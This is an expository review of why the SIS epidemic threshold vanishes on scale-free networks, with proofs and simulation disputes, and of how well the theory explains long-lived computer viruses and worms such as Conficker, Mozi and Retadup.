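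Mathematicians, who call the SIS model the contact process, have turned this argument into a guarantee. Berger, Borgs and colleagues (2005), in *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet*, proved that the infection very probably lasts for a time exponential in λ²k. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions have critical value 0*, improved the proof and supplied constants. Their lemma applies if λ is at most 1 and λ²k is at least 50. If λk/4 neighbours have the infection at the start, the number of infected nodes stays above λk/10 until at least time

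T = exp(λ²k/80)/(λk),

except with a probability of at most 7exp(−λ²k/80).

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a hub has 100,000 neighbours, 2,500 of them infected. While the hub is infected, it infects healthy neighbours at a rate of 9,750 per mean recovery time, and infected neighbours recover at a rate of 2,500. When the hub recovers, its infected neighbours reinfect it at a combined rate of 250, so it stays healthy for about 1/250 of a recovery time, during which about ten of them recover. The infection can end only after the hub has had many unusually long healthy periods. The lemma guarantees survival for about 27 mean recovery times for this hub, and about 3.6 million for a hub with 200,000 neighbours. If machines take a week to recover on average, these times are half a year and 69,000 years.

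Those figures are very cautious lower bounds, and an infection around a large hub probably lasts far longer. For a hub with fewer than about 70,000 neighbours, the lemma does not guarantee survival for even one recovery time. In *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks*, Cota, Mata and Ferreira (2018) approximate the average lifetime as 2exp(λ²k), and their simulations of stars show this kind of exponential growth. At λ = 0.1 the formula gives about 44,000 recovery times for a hub with only 1,000 neighbours.

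### Survival on the whole network

Berger and colleagues published the first rigorous analysis of the SIS model on networks grown by preferential attachment. They proved that for every positive λ, if the network is large enough (how large depends on λ), an infection that starts at a random node has a chance of becoming an epidemic, and this chance does not shrink to zero as the network grows. In their proof, an infection whose surroundings contain only nodes with far fewer than 1/λ links dies out quickly, while one that reaches a node with far more than 1/λ² links is very likely to last. The chance of survival is therefore roughly the chance of reaching a big enough hub. Chatterjee and Durrett note that the proof gives a survival time of at least exp(cN^(1/(γ−1))), where c is some positive constant. The largest hub has about N^(1/(γ−1)) links, so this is about how long that hub could sustain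 the infection on its own.

Many hubs together keep it for longer. Chatterjee and Durrett considered random networks with γ above 3 in which every node has at least three links and every node starts out infected. They proved that for any positive λ, with a probability that approaches one as the network grows, a positive fraction of the nodes is infected at every time up to

exp(N^(1−δ)),

for any δ above zero. The fraction depends on λ but not on N. This directly contradicts the positive threshold of the 2001 calculation for γ above 3.

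The proof uses all hubs whose degree k exceeds a small power of N, and calls a hub "lit" if at least λk/10 of its neighbours are infected. A hub with many infected neighbours stays lit for a time exponential in its degree. Any two nodes in these networks are at most a few times ln N steps apart, so the probability that an infection spreads from a lit hub to a given unlit hub and relights it falls only as a power of N. Hubs stay lit for far longer than a power of N, so the infection has many chances to spread from each lit hub before that hub goes out. The number of lit hubs therefore tends to rise whenever it falls, and more than three quarters of the hubs stay lit almost until the end.

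No infection can survive for longer than about exp(CN), where C is another constant. The number of links is proportional to N, so in each unit of time the chance that every node recovers and none transmits is at least exp(−CN). *Metastable Densities for the Contact Process on Power Law Random Graphs* (Mountford, Valesin and Yao, 2012) reports a separate proof that the survival time is exponential in N, and Bhamidi and colleagues extended this to all random networks whose degree distribution has a heavier-than-exponential tail. *How communities help epidemics persist* (2026) proves exponential survival at every λ for a class of networks made of overlapping groups.

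A sharp threshold is easiest to see on a random network in which every node has the same degree. *Subcritical epidemics on random graphs* (2022) recounts that the infection there survives for a time of order ln N below a critical λ, and for a time exponential in N above it. If the degree distribution has a heavy tail, there is no short-lived regime at any fixed λ once the network is large enough.

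### How many nodes a weak infection reaches

The same theorems correct the 2001 formulas for prevalence, the fraction of nodes infected. Mountford and colleagues found how prevalence depends on λ when λ is small, on large random networks where every node has degree at least 3. Their results hold up to constant factors, at times that are long but less than exponential in N.

| Exponent | Prevalence in the 2001 calculation | Prevalence proven for fixed links |
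|---|---|---|
| γ between 2 and 2.5 | λ^(1/(3−γ)) | λ^(1/(3−γ)) |
| γ between 2.5 and 3 | λ^(1/(3−γ)) | λ^(2γ−3)/[ln(1/λ)]^(γ−2) |
| γ = 3 | 2exp(−1/mλ) | λ³/ln(1/λ) |
| γ above 3 | 0 below the threshold | λ^(2γ−3)/[ln(1/λ)]^(2γ−4) |

The old formula is correct up to γ = 2.5. Mountford and colleagues compared the SIS model with a process in which each node can be infected only once. In this range, the two have the same chance of survival up to a constant factor, because the network has so many large hubs close together that reinfection hardly affects the chance of survival.

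When γ is above 2.5, the infection depends on hubs that infect their neighbours and are reinfected by them. An infection that starts at a random node survives only if it reaches a hub large enough to stay infected until it infects another large hub. If γ is above 3, the next such hub is typically about ln(1/λ) steps away. Each step multiplies the time needed by about 1/λ, so reaching that hub takes a time of order exp(c[ln(1/λ)]²). A hub with k links stays infected for a time exponential in λ²k, so it needs about [ln(1/λ)]²/λ² links. The infection is most likely to survive by starting next to such a hub and infecting it directly. The share of links that lead to nodes with more than K links falls as K^−(γ−2). Setting K to the required number of links and multiplying by λ, to account for infecting the hub, gives the last entry in the table. If γ is between 2.5 and 3, large hubs are only a few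 steps apart, and the required number of links contains only one factor of ln(1/λ).

At γ = 3, the correction to the 2001 formula is enormous for very weak infections. When λ falls from 0.01 to 0.005, prevalence falls by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁴ under the 2001 formula with m = 3, but by a factor of only about nine under the proven expression. Near λ = 0.01, the proven expression requires about a fourfold change in λ to change prevalence a hundredfold. This is closer to the weak dependence of prevalence on infectiousness that White had hoped for. The proven expression applies only to networks large enough to contain the necessary hubs.

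The table also gives the chance that an infection released on a single random machine takes hold, because the SIS model has a symmetry called duality. The probability that a node is infected at time t, if all nodes start infected, equals the probability that an infection started at that node alone is still active at time t. White had noted the same equality for machines that can all infect one another. *Critical value asymptotics for the contact process on random graphs* (2019) reports that on random networks an infection from one random node can last for a time exponential in N if λ is above the survival threshold of the corresponding infinite tree. Bhamidi and colleagues showed that this threshold is zero unless large degrees are exponentially rare.

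An infection's chance of survival depends heavily on where it starts. For preferential attachment networks, Berger and colleagues found that the average chance is a power of λ. From a typical node the chance is much smaller, about λ raised to the power ln(1/λ)/ln ln(1/λ), an exponent that keeps growing as λ falls. The average is higher because it includes a few starting points on or near large hubs. Someone who tested a weak virus by releasing it on a handful of ordinary machines could therefore easily conclude that it cannot spread.

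### The dispute over exponents above 3

In 2010, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras reached a conclusion similar to the 2009 theorem, which few physicists had noticed by then. They argued that the largest hub, once it can sustain its own infection, acts as a permanent source that infects a finite fraction of the network. Their simulations at γ = 3.5 compared whole networks with isolated stars of the same largest degree. When kmax was below 1/λ², the two had similar numbers of infected nodes. Above that, the number grew in proportion to kmax in the star and to N in the whole network.

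Goltsev and colleagues accepted the eigenvalue formula for the threshold but doubted that crossing the threshold leads to a real epidemic. They found that when γ is above 2.5, the fastest-growing pattern of infection is typically concentrated on the largest hub and its neighbours. One of their networks had 100,000 nodes, an average degree of 10, γ = 4 and a largest hub with 323 links. Its eigenvalue threshold is 0.054, but they calculated that only about 17 nodes would be infected at a spreading rate λ 10% above that. Patterns that span the network can grow only when λ is above 0.065, close to the 2001 threshold. They concluded that a true epidemic begins gradually, somewhere above the eigenvalue threshold.

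Lee, Shim and Noh (2012), in *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks*, added that the infection around each hub must eventually end by chance. If hubs are too far apart to reinfect one another, the infection dies out around them one by one, starting with the smallest. The prevalence then falls extremely slowly, as a power of 1/ln t, which can look like persistence in a simulation. Their counterexample to the eigenvalue formula is a hub with many long chains attached. As the number of chains grows, 1/Λ goes to zero, but the infection fades along each chain unless λ is above 1/2. In simulations of an artificial scale-free network with γ ≈ 3.6 whose hubs move apart as it grows, they found a threshold of 0.65 ± 0.05. They suspected that random networks with γ above 3 also have a positive threshold.

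In 2013, Boguñá and colleagues estimated that a hub infects another hub d links away at a rate of about λ[λ/(1 + λ)]^(d−1), if the infection passes along a single chain of nodes. At λ = 0.1 and a distance of five links, this happens about once in 146,000 recovery times. By the approximate formula for stars, an infection lasts that long around a hub with 1,120 links. At ten links, the time between reinfections rises to 24 billion recovery times, but a hub with about 2,300 links is enough for the infection to last that long. In a random network, distances grow only as ln N, while the largest degree grows as a power of N. So, whatever the value of λ, infections around the hubs must outlast the time between reinfections once the network is large enough.

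This argument depends on short distances. If the typical distance grows as a power of N, the threshold vanishes only if the largest degree grows faster than the distance. In the artificial network of Lee and colleagues, distances grow as N^0.61 and the largest degree as N^0.39, which explains the positive threshold they measured. Where people swap disks mainly with nearby colleagues, hubs may also be too far apart for the threshold to vanish.

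In *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold for the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Dynamics in Networks"* (2013), Lee and colleagues replied that only nodes with more than about ln N links stay infected in Boguñá and colleagues' equation. The share of such nodes shrinks as the network grows, so the prevalence would tend to zero and there would be no true epidemic. *Boguñá et al. Reply* (2014) concedes this for the equation, which tracks only infections between distant hubs. But those infections travel through the nodes in between, so these nodes must also be infected some of the time, and together with the hubs they form a finite share of the network. In new simulations at γ = 4, the prevalence stopped falling as the network grew, for values of λ above the predicted threshold but below the threshold from 2001.

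Chatterjee and Durrett proved that a positive fraction of nodes stays infected on large random networks, and Mountford and colleagues then calculated how that fraction depends on λ. The objection that the infected fraction must tend to zero is therefore wrong for these networks. The objections about hubs that are far apart remain valid for networks with long distances, which the theorems do not cover.

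The theorems also have little bearing on networks of realistic size when γ is above 3. At γ = 3.5 and λ = 0.05, a hub needs roughly 3,600 links to carry the infection to the next large hub, if the unknown constant is about one. With a smallest degree of 3, the largest hub has about 750 links in a network of a million nodes and reaches 3,600 links only in a network of about 50 million nodes. Even at that size, the expression in the table gives an infected fraction of about two in ten million. In simulations, Boguñá and colleagues found that the threshold of their smaller networks was above the 2001 value. In practice, that value is still a reasonable guide to when an infection becomes common on a network with γ above 3, although it is wrong for very large networks.

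### What stops a hub from being reinfected

Permanent immunity removes the mechanism completely, so the SIR model has a positive threshold for γ above 3, as the 2001 approach predicts. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated this model at γ = 4.5 on networks of three sizes. The eigenvalue formula predicted thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size, but the simulated threshold stayed close to 0.31, the value predicted by the degree-based calculation.

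Berger and colleagues point out that the SIS model still approximately fits a computer virus that keeps changing, even if software permanently protects machines against each known variant.

Models with temporary immunity lie between SIR and SIS. In *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence*, Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher (2026) proved that such models have no positive threshold on random networks with γ above 3 and at least three links per node. If all nodes start infected, the infection survives for a time of at least exp(N^(1−η)), for any η above zero, however weak it is and however quickly infected nodes become immune. Earlier simulations had suggested that temporary immunity restores a positive threshold for γ above 3, because a single hub then keeps the infection for much less time, and Cota and colleagues repeated this conclusion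 in 2018. In the 2026 proof, the infection persists on a "star of stars", a hub whose neighbours have many neighbours of their own. The same result holds if infected nodes isolate themselves for a while.

The outcome is different in the second model of Chatterjee and colleagues, where each healthy node isolates its infected neighbours at a rate α. If λ is less than α, the infection dies out within a time proportional to N on any network. Isolation is then more likely than transmission to happen first along every link between an infected and a healthy node. Hubs lose their advantage because any one of an infected hub's thousands of healthy neighbours can isolate it. If λ is large enough, the infection still lasts for a time exponential in N.

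Small changes to the infection rule can also change how long an infection survives. Cota and colleagues studied two such changes. In one, a healthy node with any infected neighbours catches the infection at rate λ, so many infected neighbours reinfect a hub no faster than one would. In the other, an infected node transmits to all its healthy neighbours at once, at rate λ. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a hub infects its 1,000 neighbours in this way. The last of them recovers after about 7.5 recovery times, and the hub has only about an even chance of transmitting again before then. The infection therefore lasts for perhaps a dozen recovery times, compared with tens of thousands under the standard rule.

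All three rules lead to the same mean-field equations near the threshold, but in simulations at γ = 3.5 both altered rules gave a positive threshold close to the 2001 value. At γ = 2.7 and 2.25 the threshold still fell towards zero as the networks grew. Cota and colleagues concluded that persistence through hub reinfection is more a peculiarity of the standard model than a general feature. Their conclusion calls for caution, because simulations with temporary immunity had also pointed to a positive threshold, and a later proof contradicted them.

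Machines that go offline from time to time are a similar case. *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (Moraes and Ferreira, 2026) compares networks whose links switch on and off with networks whose nodes do. On average, half of the links or nodes were active. Intermittent links had almost the same effect as removing half of the links for good. On a network of 100,000 nodes with γ = 2.75, intermittent nodes raised the threshold by up to 60% compared with removing half of the nodes for good. An infected node continues to recover while it is offline but cannot transmit, so its infection may end before it can spread.

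On a star at λ = 0.1 with up to about 1,000 neighbours, intermittent nodes had little effect beyond that of halving λ. For larger hubs, the infection's lifetime grew roughly as a power of the degree instead of exponentially. Moraes and Ferreira conjecture that this slower growth may restore a positive threshold for γ above 3. They point to the same slow growth under temporary immunity. Chatterjee and colleagues have since shown that the infection persists in that case anyway, so the analogy gives the conjecture little support. In Moraes and Ferreira's simulations at γ = 2.25, the threshold still tended to zero.

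One-way links prevent reinfection more simply, because a hub cannot be reinfected by a machine it can only send to. Müller and Metz studied one-way networks with an ordinary threshold and found that an infection just above it may still be concentrated on a small fraction of the nodes.

Fast-changing contacts and limits on degree also restore a threshold. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras thought their own result was of limited interest for human disease because people's contacts change over short periods. This makes the reshuffled network the better model, and that network has a threshold for γ above 3. Berger and colleagues showed that an infection with λ below 1/(2d) dies out quickly if no node has more than d links. With a limit of 1,000 links, their result guarantees extinction only for λ below 0.0005, although the actual threshold may be much higher.

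Most of these changes affect only networks with γ above 3. When γ is between 2 and 2.5, the infection does not need to return to the same hub, and the threshold still vanishes with permanent immunity, under the altered infection rules and, in simulations, when nodes go offline. Cota and colleagues describe an exception in which limiting the total infection a node can pass on, however many links it has, restores a positive threshold for every value of γ.

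## Does the missing threshold explain long-lived computer viruses?

The missing threshold explains how a virus can stay rare without being on the verge of extinction. It explains less well why viruses lasted for months or years. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani interpreted those long lifetimes as a sign of persistent infection on a scale-free network. But reports of individual viruses declined steadily instead of staying constant, and later worms survived largely on machines that nobody had patched or cleaned.

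### The Virus Bulletin record

*Virus Bulletin*, a magazine for anti-virus specialists, published tables of reported viruses. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed the tables from February 1996 to March 2000 and sorted 814 viruses into three groups. File viruses spread when someone runs an infected program. Boot viruses also copy themselves into the part of a disk that starts the computer, and macro viruses infect documents, so they can spread between different kinds of computer. For each group, the two physicists calculated the fraction of viruses still alive t months after first appearing.

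Most viruses vanished within two months. After that, the surviving fraction fell exponentially, as exp(−t/τ), with τ about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and 6 to 9 months for file viruses. A boot virus that survived the early drop therefore had a 42% chance of lasting another year. Anti-virus companies usually released a remedy within days or weeks of the first report, so these viruses persisted long after remedies were available.

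On a homogeneous network, the long lives of computer viruses are hard to reconcile with their rarity. Surviving for a year or more, when a virus needs only days or weeks to spread, suggests a spreading rate well above the threshold, but low prevalence implies a rate barely above it. Without a threshold, a weak virus can be both rare and persistent. Simulations on scale-free networks also seemed to match the record in other ways. Outbreaks grew as a power of time, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani believed that nobody had ever seen a real virus grow exponentially. The simulated survival curve, like the real one, had a sharp early drop and an exponential tail.

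They concluded that all three groups probably spread on scale-free networks, because the groups' survival curves had the same shape. In the preprint, they suggested that the network for boot viruses could be the network of friends who swap floppy disks. They claimed only a qualitative fit with the data in the published letter, but a perfect one in their 2002 review chapter.

The preprint also contains a remark that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani dropped from the published letter. They wrote that the viruses' lifetimes had more to do with when people adopted safety measures than with when anti-virus software became available. They thought people adopted these measures too slowly to affect how a virus spreads over days or weeks, so this could not explain the low prevalence. But slow adoption could explain the long lifetimes even if hubs played no role.

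### Viruses that the count leaves out

The analysis covered only viruses that appeared and disappeared within the 50 months, so it excluded any already circulating in February 1996 or still circulating in March 2000. This removes the longest-lived viruses, because one that lasted 40 months counted only if it appeared in the first ten, while a two-month virus could appear at any time in the first 48.

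The bias is easy to estimate if new viruses appear at a steady pace and, after the early drop, each has the same chance of disappearing every month. The table shows the τ one would then estimate from the counted viruses between months 2 and 30, roughly the range of the published plot.

| True mean lifetime (months) | Apparent τ (months) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 14 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 11.5 |
| 80 | 14 |
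| Far longer than the window | 16 |

For file viruses, the published estimate of 6 to 9 months corresponds to a true mean lifetime of about 8 to 16 months. For boot and macro viruses, the estimate of 14 months corresponds to nearly seven years, and it could hardly have exceeded 16 months however long these viruses lived. On a logarithmic plot, the surviving fraction would deviate from a straight line by at most about 20%, which is difficult to see in a small sample.

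Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked whether the window affected τ. They found that shorter windows gave compatible values, with larger fluctuations because there were fewer viruses. They do not report how short the windows were, though, and the strength of the check depends on that. In the example with a true mean of 80 months, a 25-month window would halve the apparent τ to about 7 months, but a 40-month window would only lower it to between 11 and 12, a change that larger fluctuations could easily hide. The number of viruses still in the tables in March 2000 would have been a better check, but they do not report that either.

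Reporting causes a separate problem, because a virus drops out of the tables when nobody reports it, even if it is still on some machines. Suppose that reports of every virus fall by a factor of e each year. A virus that peaks at 10 reports a month then drops below one a month after 28 months, and one that peaks at 100 does so after 55. The IBM records had shown that outbreaks differed greatly in size. If the share of viruses that peak above x reports a month falls as 1/x, the share that stay in the tables for more than t months is exp(−t/12). Outbreaks of different sizes that all decline at the same rate can therefore produce an exponential tail with a τ of about a year, on any kind of network.

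### Does the theory predict lives of about a year?

The theory explains very long lives much more easily than lives of about a year. In their 2002 chapter, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani describe the lifetime as "virtually infinite" once the network is large enough for a given λ. With m = 3, a prevalence between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred requires λ between about 0.034 and 0.063. The largest hub of a million-node Barabási–Albert network has about 3,000 links. By Cota and colleagues' approximation, that hub alone would sustain an infection for 64 recovery times at the lower λ and about 300,000 at the higher. If machines take a week to recover, those lifetimes are 15 months and 5,700 years.

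So the theory no longer needs White's coincidence to explain prevalence, but it needs a similar one to explain lifetimes, because viruses would need almost identical spreading rates to die out after about a year. The selection effect weakens this objection for boot and macro viruses, which may have survived much longer than 14 months. The objection still applies to file viruses, most of which did disappear within a year or two.

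The exponential tail in the simulations is weak support. The infection was slightly below the finite-size threshold on three of the four networks in the published plot, those with 25,000 nodes or fewer, and clearly above it only on the network of 500,000 nodes. Infections below a threshold also die out exponentially on homogeneous networks. The letter also describes a rule under which a node with many infected neighbours catches the infection no faster than a node with one, which shortens the life of an infection around a hub.

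Data on individual viruses are more informative. In *Impact of non-Poisson activity patterns on spreading processes*, Vazquez, Rácz and colleagues plotted the new infections that *Virus Bulletin* reported for six viruses, including Melissa and LoveLetter. Reports of each virus declined exponentially, by a factor of e every 11 to 14 months. The six viruses therefore seem to have been dying out slowly, whereas a persistent SIS infection would have stayed near a steady level until it ended by chance.

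The theory can allow for a slow decline if λ falls as more people install anti-virus software. But then the lifetime of a virus depends mainly on how quickly people protect their machines, as the preprint had suggested. The missing threshold still matters, because without a threshold, a falling λ makes the virus gradually rarer without eliminating it at once.

### Slow and irregular users

Vazquez and colleagues proposed instead that viruses last because people use e-mail irregularly. Standard models assume that contacts happen at a constant average rate, so gaps between them are rarely much longer than the mean. Real users send several messages in quick succession and then none for days or weeks. If someone writes ten e-mails in an hour and then nothing for ten days, an infected message that arrives at a random moment almost certainly arrives during the ten-day gap. If the user reads it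 only at the next burst of activity, the virus can't spread from that computer until then.

The waiting time follows from P(τ), where τ now stands for the gap between two e-mails by the same user and ⟨τ⟩ is its average. The probability density that a virus waits for a time t is

g(t) = (1/⟨τ⟩) ∫ P(x) dx, taken over all gaps x longer than t.

Vazquez and colleagues measured P(τ) in two sets of e-mail records. In both, it fell roughly as 1/τ up to a cutoff and exponentially beyond it. Among 3,188 users at a university, the average gap was 0.86 days and the exponential decay time was 25 days. Among 1.7 million users of a commercial provider, the average gap was 4.9 days and the decay time was about nine months. In their calculation, the decay time, not the average gap, determines how quickly new infections decline late in an outbreak.

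They tested this by simulating an outbreak on the university's e-mail history. New infections declined with a decay time of 21 days, close to the predicted 25 and far from the one day that evenly timed contacts would give. For the commercial users they predicted nine months, compared with about twelve in the *Virus Bulletin* reports. The e-mail measurements were independent of those reports, so the nine-month figure is a real prediction of the lifetime, which the 2001 letter did not offer.

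The nine-month figure is uncertain, however, because the commercial records covered only ten months. Vazquez and colleagues corrected for the limited period, but records of that length contain few gaps long enough to test the correction. The explanation also depends on the exponential cutoff. In *Spreading Dynamics Following Bursty Human Activity Patterns* (2010), Min, Goh and Vazquez found that if gaps follow a power law with no cutoff, new infections decline as a power of time, which does not match the virus reports. *Temporal Networks* (2011), a review of the field, nevertheless describes the 2006 calculation as a good match for data on real worms. But e-mail habits cannot explain why boot viruses, which spread on disks, had the same 14-month τ as macro viruses.

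Vazquez and colleagues argued that reinfection cannot explain the long decline of a single strain. They reasoned that each strain infects a user once, so the SIS model applies only when new variants keep appearing. But machines later caught the same strain of the Conficker worm repeatedly.

### Machines that nobody cleans

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is far better documented than the viruses of the 1990s. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day, infected machines contacted a changing list of internet domains for instructions. The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers, took over or blocked these domains and logged the machines that contacted them. The worm's makers largely lost control of it and later abandoned it.

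Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed these logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They could count only internet addresses, and one machine may use many. German providers, for example, typically gave a customer a new address every day. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour, which underestimates the number of infected machines but allows a fair comparison of growth and decline.

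Counts followed a similar pattern everywhere, growing rapidly, levelling off and then declining nearly exponentially. At the peak, around the end of 2010, the median country's hourly count was about one address per thousand broadband subscribers. The median decline afterwards was 37% a year, or a factor of e every 26 months, about half as fast as for the six viruses in *Virus Bulletin*. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

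White had found a prevalence of this order puzzling, but Asghari and colleagues had a simple explanation for Conficker's, which was that the worm stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable machines. At first it could infect only unpatched machines that were online, outside a firewall and had certain network ports open. Even a very infectious worm stays rare if few machines can catch it. This explanation probably does not apply to viruses on floppy disks. If only one machine in a thousand is vulnerable, a virus has to reach about a thousand machines to find its next victim. A worm that scans the internet can do this quickly, but a floppy disk would have to be put into those machines one at a time.

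Neglect explains much of the difference in infection rates between countries. After allowing for general computer development, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable Windows user at the peak as countries with little. People who run unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy. Together, unlicensed software and computer development accounted for 78% of the variation.

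The slow decline also points to neglect. Conficker could infect only certain versions of Windows, mainly XP and Vista, so the end of these systems limited how long it could last, as the arrival of hard disks had for the Brain virus. If infected machines had been typical, Conficker would have disappeared at least as fast as XP and Vista. In many countries it disappeared more slowly, which means that owners of infected machines were less likely than others to replace them. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers had repeatedly ignored warnings and that others had caught the worm again soon after removing it.

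Some viruses of the 1990s could also have disappeared because the platform they depended on fell out of use, but the survival curves cannot show this. The curves measure time from each virus's first appearance, so viruses that disappeared together when people stopped using floppy disks would have different lifetimes. A plot of disappearances by calendar date would reveal such an effect.

Asghari and colleagues tried to fit standard epidemic models to the Conficker data but abandoned the attempt. The SIR model fitted reasonably well, but it assumes that machines are never reinfected, and they knew that some had been. In some countries, several combinations of parameters also fitted equally well. Nearly six years of detailed logs were not enough to identify the correct model, so a few survival curves from published tables are unlikely to be enough.

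Later counts suggest that Conficker's decline slowed. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared. PC Authority's *Forgotten Conficker worm resurfaces to infect systems with WannaCry* says that Rodney Joffe, who had led the Working Group, put the figure at about 600,000 in 2017. Ilta-Sanomat's *Kaaos iski yllättäen*, a Finnish news report, cites a New York Times estimate of about 500,000 for 2019. If the number had fallen by 37% a year from one million in 2014, it would have been about 300,000 in 2017 and little more than 100,000 in 2019.

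Joffe's explanation was that new machines caught the worm as old ones went offline, which would make Conficker a truly persistent infection. Another possibility is that the machines still infected by then were those least likely to be cleaned. The counts are too rough to decide between the two. Joffe also described the number of infected machines as roughly constant for at least five years, which conflicts with the counts of nearly a million for 2014 and over 700,000 for about 2015.

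Joffe reported that a measurable number of computers with Conficker had also caught WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted people's files and used the same Windows file-sharing port. This supports the explanation from neglect, though it shows only where WannaCry spread, not how long it lasted. Asghari and colleagues had found a similar overlap between Conficker and GameoverZeus, a network of hijacked computers. About 15% of GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs, or 6% when they compared the two lists day by day. Even 6% is far more than chance would produce for two rare infections.

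### Reinfection inside local networks

Conficker's second version, released in December 2008, also spread through USB sticks and shared folders. A patch closed only the original route, so patched machines could be infected again. Patrick Runald, a researcher at the security company Websense who had helped with several clean-ups, described this in Infosecurity Magazine's *Thoughts from a security researcher on Conficker* and wrote that the best way to clean a company's network was to switch it off completely and treat one machine at a time. Several organisations told the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, that their cleaned machines had become infected again after a restart.

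The SIS model fits these cases well, but on a small, densely connected group rather than a network with enormous hubs. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* describes a law firm where old Windows XP machines carried the worm on the same network as the conference phones. Such local clusters can keep an infection going for years, a possibility White considered in 1998. But his objection still applies, because a cluster does not explain how the infection reaches the rest of the world. Conficker could spread that far by scanning the internet, which most viruses of the 1990s could not do.

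### A botnet that outlived its removal

The clearest case of persistence through reinfection is Mozi, a worm that has infected routers, video recorders and similar devices since 2019. In late 2023, someone, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed it from infected devices. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day over ten months of monitoring in 2025. Earlier studies found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

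The median infection lasted 10.4 hours and the average about two days, so by 2025 Mozi had survived the update by about 300 times the length of an average infection. The number of infected devices stayed stable because devices became infected as fast as others recovered. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions of the program, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. They identified each infection by a number that Mozi generates afresh every time, so some of the new infections were probably in devices that had been infected before. Mozi was also infecting new devices. At one Pakistani provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025, perhaps because the provider had connected a batch of old devices.

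Mozi has hubs, but they play a different role from those in the 2001 theory. Infected devices keep lists of one another to pass on instructions, and 710 long-lived devices appeared in these lists especially often. To spread the infection, however, infected devices scan the internet for vulnerable ones, so any infected device can try to reach any other device. This is close to White's simplest case, which has an ordinary threshold. Mozi persists because it is well above that threshold, and it is rare because few devices are vulnerable.

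Mirai infected similar devices through default passwords, with about 200,000 to 300,000 infected at its peak. Mohammed and colleagues cite research that followed its variants for six years. Mirai lasted as a family of related programs, so new variants could infect devices whose owners had removed an older one. This is the only explanation here that Vazquez and colleagues had accepted as a form of reinfection.

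### Copies in a drawer

Some copies of a virus survive outside any network. The worm Retadup spread on USB sticks in 2017. In 2019, French police took over its control servers and ordered it to delete itself from more than 850,000 machines. Copies remained on USB sticks and on computers without internet access, according to the Russian news report *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (CNews, 2026). In 2024, unknown attackers re-registered the old servers' domain names. When someone now plugs in an infected stick, the worm contacts one of these domains and downloads modern malware. The security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 such attempts between January and September 2026, although this does not show how many machines became infected.

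In the SIS model, an infection that has left every node can never return. Real viruses can survive on a forgotten USB stick or in a backup made while a machine was infected. These copies do not transmit anything while in storage, so they do not affect the spreading rate λ, and network monitoring cannot detect them. They can restart an outbreak years after the last active infection has gone, even if λ was below the threshold all along.

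## Is the internet scale-free in the way the theory needs?

Some maps of the internet come close to a power law, but viruses do not spread along the links in those maps. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani relied on evidence about routers and network operators, and assumed that e-mail contacts have a similar structure. Later studies of e-mail found large hubs but reached different conclusions about whether the contacts follow a power law. Most of the theory requires only large hubs. Worms that try random addresses can spread without them.

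### Five networks called the internet

| Network | Node | Link | What spreads along the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | A router | A cable or other direct connection | Hardly any malware |
| Network operators | A provider, company or university | An agreement to exchange traffic | No malware |
| Web | A page | A hyperlink | A worm that finds servers by following hyperlinks |
| E-mail contacts | A user | One user's computer holds the other's address | E-mail viruses such as Melissa and LoveLetter |
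| Possible packets | A machine | One machine can send data to the other | Scanning worms such as Code Red and Slammer |

In the preprint of their 2001 letter, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani noted that many viruses travel by e-mail. They concluded that the connections between individuals should have "essentially the topology of the Internet", because e-mail travels through it.

A scale-free network of routers does not imply a scale-free network of e-mail contacts. An e-mail passes through many routers without infecting them, and its route doesn't affect which addresses the recipient keeps. Two people who use the same mail server can have address books with three entries and three thousand. The physicist Mark Newman, quoted on the 2001 result in APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly*, thought such models only roughly approximate how the internet works. He later helped to measure a real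 e-mail network, which *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) describes as entirely distinct from the physical network of optical fibres. The two networks could still have similar degree distributions, but only measurements of e-mail contacts can show that.

### Routers and network operators

*On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology* (Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos, 1999) made the internet a standard example of a scale-free network. The paper used routing tables from 1997 and 1998 to map which operators exchange traffic, and a 1995 map of about 3,900 routers. Plots of the number of nodes against degree on logarithmic scales were close to straight lines, with slopes that gave γ of about 2.2 for operators and 2.5 for routers.

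*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle et al., 2005) disputed the idea that hubs hold the router network together. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Operators need fast connections in the core of their networks, so the routers with the most links sit at the edge, where they collect traffic from many customers. Two networks with the same list of degrees can have their hubs in different places.

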